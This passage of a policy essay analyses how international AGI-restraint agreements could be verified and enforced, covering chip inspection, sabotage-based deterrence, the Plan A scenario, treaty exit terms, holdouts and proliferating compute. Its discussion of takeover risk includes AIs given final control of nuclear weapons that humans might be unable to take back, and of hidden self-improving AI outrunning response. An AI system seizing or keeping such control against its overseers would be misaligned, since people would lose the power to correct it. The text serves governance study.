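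Some checks would catch cheating before the response window opened. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes fitting AI chips with a processor that can prove what the chip has done, and randomly testing about one in every thousand finished devices. If a state slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors would have a 63% chance of testing at least one, and with 3,000 the chance would be 95%. If the tests reveal tampering, a large scheme would probably fail before anyone had trained a forbidden model. Sampling cannot catch chips from a secret factory or the ordinary chips that countries already own.

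Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. Real monitors make mistakes, and mathematical models of inspection have long allowed for this. The field began with Dresher and Kuhn's work on arms treaties that one side wants to break in secret. According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), later models include the probabilities of false alarms and missed violations.

False alarms make cooperation less valuable, because two honest countries may end up racing. Adding a 10% chance of this over the period the game covers to Gan's formulas raises the monitoring needed at the start from 0.032 to 0.041 findings a month and lowers the most the parties will pay for from 0.056 to 0.050. The last supportable month falls from 18.9 to about 8. A true finding can also fail to help if it comes from a spy the government won't expose, because the accused country can deny it and call the accuser's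 restart a breakout.

### What makes a breakout decisive

The response window ends when the follower overtakes the leader's paused AI. Being overtaken matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it to disable its rival. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but then has nobody to copy and slows down. Even if the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field, at month 39.6. If all that matters is who builds such AI first, this breakout would fail and nobody would need to deter it.

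The true window could also be shorter than Gan assumes, if a hidden AI could do serious damage well before it overtook the leader. Gan also assumes that the cheat's chips are already running, so the window could be longer if the cheat had to build a data centre first. Finke reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months.

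The game also has only two players. A third country able to break out would need monitoring as well, and could overtake two rivals that monitored only each other.

### Whether compute has to keep growing

The time the follower needs to catch up shrinks during the pause because compute keeps growing, and a treaty could limit that growth. If neither country added chips, the follower would still need about a year to catch up, however long the pause lasted.

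Plan A deliberately lets compute grow. According to *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, extra compute would let developers use safer but less efficient methods, and governments can guard chips more easily than they can stop algorithms from leaking. The post concedes that the new chips would be "dry tinder" if the deal failed and the countries resumed racing, so the plan puts them where they would be easy to destroy.

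A freeze on chips would not stop AI progress by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds a year, which has roughly the same effect as tripling the number of chips. Gan's model has compute quadrupling each year. If algorithms kept improving at the old rate, freezing the number of chips would slow progress by only about a fifth. How long an agreement lasts would then depend largely on the ban on research, which is much harder to check than the number of chips.

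## Enforcement after a violation, and how agreements end

Suppose monitors find a large undeclared data centre in a country that has signed an agreement, and its government says the centre is used for weather forecasting. Other governments have to decide whether to believe this, how long to wait for proof, and what to do if the proof never comes. The only response in Gan's game is for them to restart their own programmes, which would not stop the suspected one.

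### Who decides, and how quickly

The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the United States or China block a finding against itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the decision to a council of 15 states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats, and the other ten serve two-year terms. Each has one vote, and none has a veto. A complaint goes through four steps:

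1. A state notifies the accused state and the council. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.
2. If the explanation is unconvincing, the council can approve a challenge inspection by majority vote. The accused must then admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves.
3. The council decides, again by majority, whether there was a violation.
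4. It can then demand more monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

The tentative draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove the builders' intent.

An accused state that used all the time it is allowed could keep inspectors out for six days, plus however long the council took to vote. In six days, 10,000 undeclared H100s could do five times the banned amount of training. The delay hardly matters if a cheating state needs 12 months to overtake its rival, as at the start of Gan's example, but it could matter a great deal if the hidden AI were already improving itself.

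Majority voting removes the veto but may keep the great powers from joining. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of another plan, predicts that China would reject any arrangement in which other countries could outvote it. The United States might well object too.

### From sanctions to force

The tentative draft's responses range from questions to military strikes.

| Response | Who can begin it | Main weakness |
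|---|---|---|
| Questions and inspection | Any member can ask, and the council approves inspections | The accused has days to hide evidence |
| Extra monitoring or surrender of chips | The council | The violator has to cooperate |
| Trade, financial and visa sanctions | Members, with or without a call from the council | A breakout may succeed before they hurt |
| Loss of chip supply | The treaty's agency, which has to authorise sales | The violator keeps the chips it already has |
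| Cyber sabotage | Any member with credible evidence | The violator can repair the damage or retaliate |
| Seizure or destruction of facilities | Any member with credible evidence | It could start a war |

The draft calls the last two "protective actions" and allows them only as a last resort. A state must first try measures such as sanctions, except in an emergency. It must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to treat a measured attack as aggression and not to retaliate against it. The council reviews each attack afterwards and can penalise a state that acted without good reason.

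The case for including force is that the other penalties may be too weak or too slow. A government that expects superintelligence to give it control of the future can tolerate losing trade for a year. The draft also argues that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so destroying the project is self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter.

The legal argument is doubtful because Article 51 permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not obviously an armed attack. The promise not to retaliate is also least reliable when a strike occurs, because the state under attack has probably already broken the treaty. If that state has nuclear weapons, a strike on its data centres could start the kind of war the agreement was meant to make less likely.

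Attackers can also be wrong, as the United States was about Iraq's weapons in 2003. Under the draft, a state judges for itself whether its evidence is credible, and the council reviews the attack only afterward, when people may already have been killed. Requiring a vote before any attack would reduce this danger, but it would also warn the target and give it time to copy its model elsewhere.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

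In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that needs no council and, in its simplest form, no treaty. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the idea against its critics. It would work roughly as follows:

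1. Each power spies on its rivals' AI projects and prepares ways to disrupt them.
2. It tells them what it will not tolerate. The clearest example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research without people and could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.
3. If a rival goes ahead, the power begins with limited sabotage and escalates. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a range from cyberattacks to strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.
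4. The rival gives up the most dangerous methods, or slows down because it has to spend so much on protecting itself.
5. Both sides come to prefer inspections and agreed limits to living under constant threat of sabotage.

Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM disrupts a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is feasible because leading data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and because their chips come from a fragile supply chain.

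Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or suffers sabotage, so it might as well try. By Gan's numbers, a cheat that suffers sabotage and returns to the pause ends up with 1.9, compared with 2.5 for complying and 3.2 for a successful breakout. Sabotage therefore has to succeed at least 54% of the time to deter cheating. The threat to race needs only a 32% chance of being carried out in time, because a race leaves the cheat with 1.0. If sanctions took a further 0.9 from the cheat, sabotage would deter cheating as well as the threat to race does, and it would stop the dangerous programme instead of adding another.

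Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race, because defending against sabotage uses resources that would otherwise go into research. A state that fortifies its data centres and refuses to negotiate also reveals its intentions.

David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. If Abecassis is right, states would have to set their red line earlier, when they had less evidence of danger and an attack would be harder to justify.

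Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* criticises the comparison with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja report that he and Oscar Delaney doubt that retaliation would be reliable or that victims could identify their attackers. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because sabotage that disables a project stops it regardless of who was responsible. But a government that doesn't know who sabotaged its project may retaliate against the wrong country.

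They also argue that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They say frightened states would attack each other's projects anyway, and clear warnings would make those attacks less haphazard. This is a good answer to someone who expects an unrestrained race, but a less convincing reason to prefer MAIM to a treaty that let inspectors check a suspicion before anyone acted on it.

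### Plan A

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China deliberately make their new data centres easy for each other to destroy. The project recommends this course, called Plan A, but does not predict that governments will take it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* summarises the timeline:

- **2029:** The two countries agree to avoid a race. They then find almost all their AI chips and move them to data centres that the other side can audit.
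- **Early 2030s:** Companies train more capable AIs under a limit that both governments raise at the same rate. They publish their research so that outsiders can spot dangerous work.
- **2035:** Development pauses at about the level of the most brilliant people. These AIs work on alignment under heavy guard.
- **2040:** Development restarts and leads to superintelligence, provided that the alignment work has succeeded.

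Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, explains its enforcement method, "mutually assured compute destruction", in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Each country's chips, American and Chinese, would stop working unless the other country kept sending them a code. In case someone found a way around the codes, each country would also build its new data centres within the other's reach, the United States in a country such as Mongolia and China in one such as Canada.

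If China began a forbidden project, the United States could withhold the codes and seize China's sites in Canada. Staff there would probably destroy the chips first to keep them from the Americans. China would do the same to the American sites, and both countries would return to roughly the computing power they had before the deal. Kokotajlo wants these seizures to be damaging enough that neither country resorts to them over a trade dispute, but less likely to start a world war than missile strikes on Virginia or Shanghai.

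Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates how quickly an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly design better AIs, could happen if the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed the chips. Under the plan, the world's AI compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The other side would have to detect the explosion, decide what to do and destroy the chips in that time.

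Forethought mainly doubts that governments would choose to destroy data centres. Fear of retaliation keeps a state from launching a nuclear attack first, but under Plan A the same fear could keep a state from punishing a violation, because it would lose its own data centres too. By 2040 it might also have to destroy chip factories and robots, and with them most of its economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because its compute would drop from more than half of the United States' to only a tenth once both had to rely on their older chips.

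Kokotajlo accepts that governments might lose their nerve, but thinks they would act if they were frightened enough. If they weren't, he reasons, the evidence would probably suggest that the project was fairly safe, and the world would still have gained several years to prepare. His argument depends on governments judging the danger correctly, and he says his team's greatest worry is that regulators will approve something dangerous. In about 100 war games his team ran, countries often agreed to shut AI down, but usually too late.

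Forethought suggests letting AI systems carry out the destruction automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could wreck two economies before anyone checked it. Forethought also proposes freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly, so that less computing power is available if the deal fails. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative but points out that an algorithm, unlike a data centre, can't be destroyed once invented.

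The deal also provides few options between complaining and destroying everything. In one episode of the scenario, American regulators want to ban a Chinese company's research, but Chinese regulators think it is safe. The two presidents threaten and bargain until they agree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that a real agreement would give them a procedure for settling the dispute. It adds that a country less dependent on AI could trigger the destruction simply to weaken its rival. In a reply, one of the plan's authors said the team had considered how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure, but thought even this version was much safer than no deal.

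The host countries would also have a say. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, criticizes the plan for treating Canada and Mongolia as convenient places on a map. Kokotajlo says other countries could take their place and expects some to volunteer in return for money and influence over AI.

### How an agreement could end

Governments are more likely to accept limits if they know how the limits could end. Finke examined major arms control and environmental treaties and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most only cover how a member can leave. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, for example, had no end date but let either side withdraw if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. The United States withdrew in 2002 to build more defences.

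Finke grades seven ways to end or relax limits on AI. The criteria include whether the limits loosen when AI development has become safe enough (accuracy) and whether everyone can tell if that condition has been met (verifiability). Finke also grades how much freedom members keep (sovereignty) and how well similar terms have worked before (precedent).

| Condition for lifting the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
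|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

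Progress in safety does best on accuracy, which Finke considers the most important criterion, but such progress is hard to define. In one experiment Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI produce harmful output, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have relaxed its limits too soon. A record without incidents is easier to check, but anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose, and the safety of today's AI is weak evidence that a much more powerful one would be safe.

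Finke recommends a five-year agreement that also creates an organisation to propose conditions for lifting the limits. If members cannot agree on the conditions within the five years, they can extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A state that wants to race could easily end the agreement by rejecting every proposal and refusing an extension. The tentative draft has the opposite problem, because it has no end date and a single member can block any amendment to its main text.

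The two proposals also differ on withdrawal. Finke would require only four months' notice, so that members could respond if an outsider started building a frontier data centre. The tentative draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Other states could still attack it afterwards if it tried to build a superintelligence. These terms make withdrawal much safer for everyone else, but a government that wanted to resume development would have little reason to leave openly when it could cheat and keep its chips.

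Plan A calls for a delay of about ten years, partly because arms treaties tend to collapse. Astral Codex Ten adds that a secret project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors might miss could reach superintelligence in somewhat more than a decade, and that cheaper training will eventually make cheating so easy that it can't be reliably detected. Some critics prefer a halt of 25 years or more. In a discussion of the plan, one of its authors conceded that a full shutdown might be better if governments were willing.

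### If the enforcers abuse their power

An institution able to stop AGI everywhere would know where the world's AI chips were, decide who could use them, and help decide when states could attack one another. Whoever controlled it could keep rivals weak long after the danger had passed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the current AI race creates more.

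The tentative draft divides power between the council and an agency whose director serves four years, with one possible renewal. In an emergency, the director alone can change training limits, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The council can remove the director with ten votes. These rules protect members from a rogue official better than from a group of powerful states. The council can meet with only ten members present, so six votes could be enough to change the limits for the whole world.

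Surveillance is a more immediate danger. Under Plan A, monitors could read most of what people ask AIs, when businesses, politicians and journalists would be relying on AIs for nearly everything. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan allows at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for services that keep no record of users' conversations, but up to 100 billion for services that can keep records. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work with far more private use. A commenter answered that the governments in charge would have every reason to drop the privacy rules and keep the monitoring.

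The plan's main safeguard is openness. Companies in many countries would have advanced AI, and anyone could read the research and see how developers trained each model. This would make it harder for one government or company to gain secret control. Kokotajlo also suggests that the Supreme Court or a congressional committee could oversee an American president's decisions about AI. China has no comparable body independent of the Communist Party. Openness can expose an abuse of power, but someone must be strong enough to stop it, and the states that control enforcement are the most likely abusers.

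Plan A could also make enforcement permanent. In Astral Codex Ten's account, once people are very sure that their AIs are aligned, perhaps around 2040, they would give the AIs final control over matters such as nuclear weapons. Elected and party leaders would keep running everyday policy. An aligned AI could then refuse to take part in a coup or start a war. But if people discovered years later that the AIs were not aligned, they might be unable to take back control.

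## People who will not be persuaded and the growing number able to build AGI

Gan's game has two players, and most plans for enforcement focus on the United States and China. Even if both governments believed in the danger and kept their agreement, somebody else could still build AGI. A holdout is an actor who is able to build dangerous AI, now or later, and has not been persuaded to refrain. Some holdouts would stop if they saw different evidence or could trust their rivals to stop too, while others would stop only if forced.

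### Why people hold out

Some people doubt that the danger is close. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of imminent superintelligence with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the tasks that AI should manage according to extrapolations from benchmarks are 33 times longer than those it completes at OpenAI, and 41 times longer than those it completes at Google. Naam does not build AI, but a laboratory head who agreed with him would see little reason to stop. Since this doubt rests on measurements, new measurements could remove it. But they may come too late, because an AI that can do a year of research unaided may leave little time to act.

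Other people accept the danger but expect to win. *AI 2040* guesses that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand that their race could end in extinction or in rule by a tiny group. It suggests that each continues because he considers himself a lesser evil than his rivals or Xi Jinping. The four have not said this themselves. If this guess is right, more warnings about AI in general will not help. Such a leader would have to conclude that his own project is dangerous, or that nobody worse will win if he stops. No argument can guarantee that nobody worse will win, but monitoring and enforcement might.

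A third group thinks nobody can stop the race. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, and Scher and colleagues report that he has indicated he takes part because the race would happen without him. Someone who believes this might stop on seeing proof that everyone else had stopped, so verification could do more here than further argument. The belief is also convenient for anyone who wants to stay in the race, and only a real chance to stop together would show who holds it sincerely.

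A few people would welcome AI replacing humanity. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and should not resist it. A warning that AI will replace us does not deter someone who thinks it should. It might help to argue that an AI nobody can control may care about nothing of value, which would disappoint even people who want AI to succeed us. If that argument failed, only a rule backed by force would stop them from building it.

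Finally, many of the people who will be able to build AGI in ten years have probably not heard the case for stopping, though the heads of the leading laboratories all have. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers. Both projects are far from AGI, but they did not need anyone's permission, and an accord among four American companies would not bind them. Newcomers may be the easiest people to convince, as they were at the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied, but a campaign cannot reach research groups that do not exist yet.

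### One holdout among many

Suppose each actor able to build AGI has a 5% chance of remaining unpersuaded, independently of the others. With n actors, the chance that all of them refrain is 0.95ⁿ. The last column shows how small each actor's chance of remaining unpersuaded would have to be for a 90% chance that all refrain.

| Capable actors | Chance that all refrain | Chance of holding out needed for 90% |
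|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 36% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.2% |

Persuading 95% of people would be an extraordinary success in any of the experiments on AI persuasion. But if 50 actors each independently had a 5% chance of deciding to build AGI, the chance that all of them would refrain is only about 8%. Repeated decisions add risk in the same way as additional actors. If five actors reconsider every year for ten years, each with a fresh 5% chance of deciding to build, they also make 50 decisions, and the chance that all of them refrain throughout is again about 8%.

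The 5% is invented, and the assumption of independence is probably wrong. The actors see much of the same evidence, so they are more likely to all be convinced together. Suppose there is an even chance that researchers find compelling evidence of danger, and that each actor has a 1% chance of holding out if they do and a 9% chance if they don't. The average chance of holding out is still 5%, but the chance that all 50 actors refrain rises from 8% to 31%. If every actor reacted identically, that chance would be 95%, however many actors there were.

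Governments can also make decisions for other people. If 50 companies are regulated by five governments, and each government can bind its own companies, only five decisions matter and the chance returns to 77%. This is a large part of the case for turning persuasion into law. A campaign that convinces a government does not have to convince every company in the country, including any founded later.

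Restraint by cautious actors may also tempt reckless ones to continue, because it improves their chance of winning. Even an actor convinced of the danger has to consider whether everyone else will refrain. If each actor independently has a 95% chance of refraining, then in a group of five, each can be 81% confident that the other four will all refrain. In a group of 50, that confidence falls to 8%. In Gan's two-player example, a state that put the risk of catastrophe at 60% would hold back only if it was at least 13% confident that its rival would too. A two-player example is only a rough guide to larger groups, but the comparison suggests that a small chance of holdouts could lead even frightened actors to resume racing.

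### What makes the number grow

The number of actors able to build AGI depends on how much computing power it takes and how many people can get that much. Chips are becoming more plentiful, and *AI 2040* assumes the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. Algorithms are also improving. At the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year.

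Suppose the first AGI costs $10 billion to train, a figure chosen only for illustration. At constant chip prices, training the same system would cost about $1.1 billion two years later, $120 million after four years and $14 million after six. Over those six years, the number of organisations able to afford it would grow from a few companies and governments to thousands, and it would grow faster if chips became cheaper.

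It is hard to tell whether this historical rate still holds. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, analysed the scores of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, where lower scores are better. The scores fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, so one year now brings about as much improvement as seven did before.

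Few others could follow OpenAI if it achieved this mainly by using more chips, but if it found more efficient methods, others could eventually learn them and build the same thing for less money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, so when it fixed the problem around March 2026, it got the benefit of two years of ordinary research at once, and larger training runs followed. This explanation fits the timing well, and it would mean that the sevenfold rate is partly a one-time catch-up and will not last for years.

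As Kaplan points out, the scores also leave out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. So an actor with a mediocre pretrained model but good reinforcement learning could be closer to AGI than its score suggests.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish the weights of their models, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough chips can then run the model, modify it and remove its safeguards. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far the best open models trailed closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched them. On 3 December, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on an index where the best closed model scored 368, and a closed model had reached its level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days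 behind closed models.

Other measurements are broadly similar. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* estimates four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The private figure may be the better guide to ability, since developers can tune a model to do well on a test they know. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released. A three-month lag also means a larger gap in ability when frontier models are improving faster.

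Even the longest of these estimates is under a year. If a company released an AGI and the pattern held, people all over the world could download a similar system within months, and most of them would never have attended a briefing. They would still need chips to run it, but price is not much of an obstacle. Mozilla reports that in September the best open model trailed the best closed model by three index points and cost 60% as much to use.

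Governments could ban the release of model weights, but according to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban this summer and decided against it. Governments cannot recall weights that are already public, so the draft by Scher and colleagues lets people run existing open models and bans only large modifications to them.

### Publication, copying and theft

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes expects people playing with small models to discover a far more efficient kind of AI and publish it, after which tens of thousands of actors could train a superintelligence from scratch. Persuasion would be hopeless in that world. Even if each of 10,000 capable actors independently had only a one-in-10,000 chance of holding out, the chance that all of them refrain would be only 37%. An opposing view in a discussion of Plan A is that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, so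 small groups will not get far alone.

Plan A would deliberately increase the number of capable actors by making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. It relies on monitoring and enforcement to restrain them. In the same discussion, one critic wanted penalties for sharing advances in AI, noting that the United States has long restricted what experts may publish about radar and nuclear weapons. Others replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. They added that the American and Chinese governments would both know about any breakthrough and could use it in secret. Secrecy makes it easier for a government to hide a project from its own citizens, although publishing research makes hidden projects easier to start.

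A follower can also learn from a closed model by distillation, which means training a new model on a better model's answers. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that American agencies help companies counter distillation and that Congress close gaps in chip controls. The AI Futures Project says its plan still needs better ways to limit what a rival can gain from distillation.

A country or criminal group could gain AGI overnight by stealing the weights of a finished system, because it would not need to train its own. Plan A assumes that governments become confident in their defences against theft quickly enough to resume development in January 2030. The AI Futures Project would extend the pause if they were not confident, but the plan still depends on governments eventually agreeing on whether theft is possible.

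### Whether restraint only postpones the problem

Yudkowsky combined these trends in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons he expects AGI to kill everyone. He argues that people cannot just decide not to build it, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Weaker and weaker actors will then reach that point with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power. If all the powerful actors refrain, they only delay the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software is brought to a severe halt everywhere on Earth.

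If the number of capable actors grew from one to six in two years and continued at that rate, it would reach 36 after four years. Yudkowsky gives only the growth from one to six. If each actor had an independent 5% chance of holding out, the chance that all would refrain would fall from 95% to 74% after two years and 16% after four, by which time persuading today's leaders would have achieved very little.

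One reply is that a few states control the supply of chips and can impose limits on everyone else. If the United States, China and the countries closest to them all joined a coalition, MIRI thinks outsiders would have almost no chance of making cutting-edge AI chips. The outsiders' stock would also shrink as chips wore out and became obsolete.

Better algorithms would slowly erode this advantage. If outsiders had 1% of the coalition's compute, and the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds a year, then after a little over four years they could do what the coalition could do at the start. MIRI acknowledges the risk but thinks a state with few chips would need many years of research. That seems right, because past progress came from a worldwide industry with enormous computing power, and a small isolated programme would find improvements much more slowly. But if people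 elsewhere kept publishing their improvements, the programme could use those instead of finding its own.

A second reply is that leaders who stop also slow their followers, who depend on copying them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Lifland and colleagues expect it would take about a year. If both countries stopped but nobody restrained the rest of the world, Scher and colleagues think the next-closest actor would catch up in a couple of years. Building a superintelligence could take considerably longer than catching up. Still, these delays are short, given that they depend on persuading the most powerful people in the world.

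A delay may still be all humanity needs. If researchers had a 10% chance each year of finding a reliable way to align a superintelligence, they would have a 19% chance of succeeding within two years and a 65% chance within ten. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so their draft allows for a pause lasting decades. On this view, Yudkowsky is right that restraint does not remove the deadline, but postponing it can still matter a great deal if it gives researchers time to find a solution.

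His argument is strongest against persuasion alone and weaker against an agreement that controls both chips and research, which he allows as an exception. MIRI, which he co-founded, has drafted such an agreement. Whether it could work depends on the countries that refuse to sign and the projects that go undetected.

### Countries that do not sign

A country outside an agreement can weaken it without building a superintelligence. Members have to pay to monitor that country, and small countries may hesitate to join while the cost is high and few others share it. The outside country's companies can undercut members' companies by ignoring safety rules, and member governments can secretly move research there. MIRI proposes an answer to each problem.

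| What an outside country could do | MIRI's answer | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Build large clusters | Cut off chips and chipmaking equipment | The chips it already owns keep working for years |
| Rent chips in member countries | Check what members' chips are running | The methods for this are immature |
| Hire members' AI researchers | Make it illegal to help banned research anywhere, and pay for safer jobs | A few experts may be enough |
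| Sell cheaper AI services | Ban imports of them | People can still download open models |
| Improve algorithms | Use diplomatic and economic pressure, then sabotage | Small experiments are hard to detect |

MIRI would also reward countries for joining, mainly by giving them access to the coalition's computers for useful work and helping poorer members with the costs. This should appeal more to a country that wants cheap AI for its hospitals than to one that wants superintelligence. A company outside the agreement has a particularly bad incentive, because it would keep the profits if its AI worked but never pay for the damage if its AI killed everyone.

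Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's existing arrangement for nuclear technology. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by its principles and admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

MIRI hopes for at least as much participation as the Non-Proliferation Treaty has, and points to North Korea and Iran as examples of how other countries can respond to a state that defies the treaty. North Korea has faced crippling sanctions, and Iran's nuclear programme has been repeatedly sabotaged. Even with 191 parties, the treaty did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel from building nuclear weapons without joining, or North Korea from building them after leaving. The world has survived these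 four failures, but Scher and colleagues say that nobody can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once.

### How much hidden compute is too much

Countries that sign an agreement can also cheat. In one branch of *AI 2040*, China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is only 0.25% of the world's total, or 0.5% of what companies use for AI research. The project takes more than a decade to build a superintelligence, while the scenario's open race takes about a year from the same starting point. When a reader asked about the difference, an author answered that compute drives progress and the covert project has very little of it.

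The AI Futures Project's best guess is that an intelligence explosion goes about six times slower with a tenth of the compute (80% range of 3.5 to 8 times). If the same relationship held at even lower levels of compute, a project with 200 times less compute would go about 60 times slower (18 to 120 times across the same range). Published algorithms could speed up such a project considerably.

The draft treaty is far stricter. It permits no unmonitored cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and 500,000 H100-equivalents could complete the largest training run it allows in about half an hour. The two plans differ so much partly because Plan A keeps improving the AI that everyone knows about, so a small secret project stays behind. Under the draft, known AI does not improve, so any secret progress puts the cheater ahead. One of Plan A's authors made a similar point about proposals to dismantle the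 chip industry, saying that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage under Plan A but might matter in a world that had given up advanced computing.

The tolerable amount shrinks as algorithms improve, whatever it is at the start. The table shows how many chips could do the work of 500,000 today, both if the compute needed fell threefold each year and if an agreement halved that factor to 1.5. The last column applies the threefold rate to the draft's limit of 16 chips.

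| Years later | Equal to 500,000 today, threefold rate | Equal to 500,000 today, 1.5-fold rate | Equal to 16 today, threefold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167,000 | 333,000 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 56,000 | 222,000 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 19,000 | 148,000 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2,100 | 66,000 | 0.07 |

At the threefold rate, a project that intelligence agencies could easily find today would fit into a cluster they might miss five years later. The draft's limit would fall below a single chip within three years. Officials could keep lowering the limit, but it would eventually cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

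This is why the draft bans research as well as large training runs, and why Plan A tries to get most of its progress from extra chips instead of better algorithms. Scher and colleagues also considered scrapping the chips and chip factories. A country that wanted to break out might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give everyone else time to notice, but people would lose the AI they already use. They chose to keep the chips and rely on inspectors. Plan A also relies on better inspection, and one author expects improved lie detectors and privacy-preserving checks to make governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists.

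## How an AI inspector would check an agreement

A government that keeps an agreement still has to convince a rival that expects it to cheat. The best evidence is in its data centres: the code its engineers wrote, the logs of every job, and the questions people asked its models. But those records also contain trade secrets, customers' data and perhaps military plans, and a foreign inspector who reads them will remember some of what they contain. Harack and colleagues point out that people can verifiably wipe a computer's memory but not a human's. An AI inspector would therefore examine the confidential records or code, report only whether their owner had kept the rules, and then have its memory wiped.

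### The precedent in nuclear inspection

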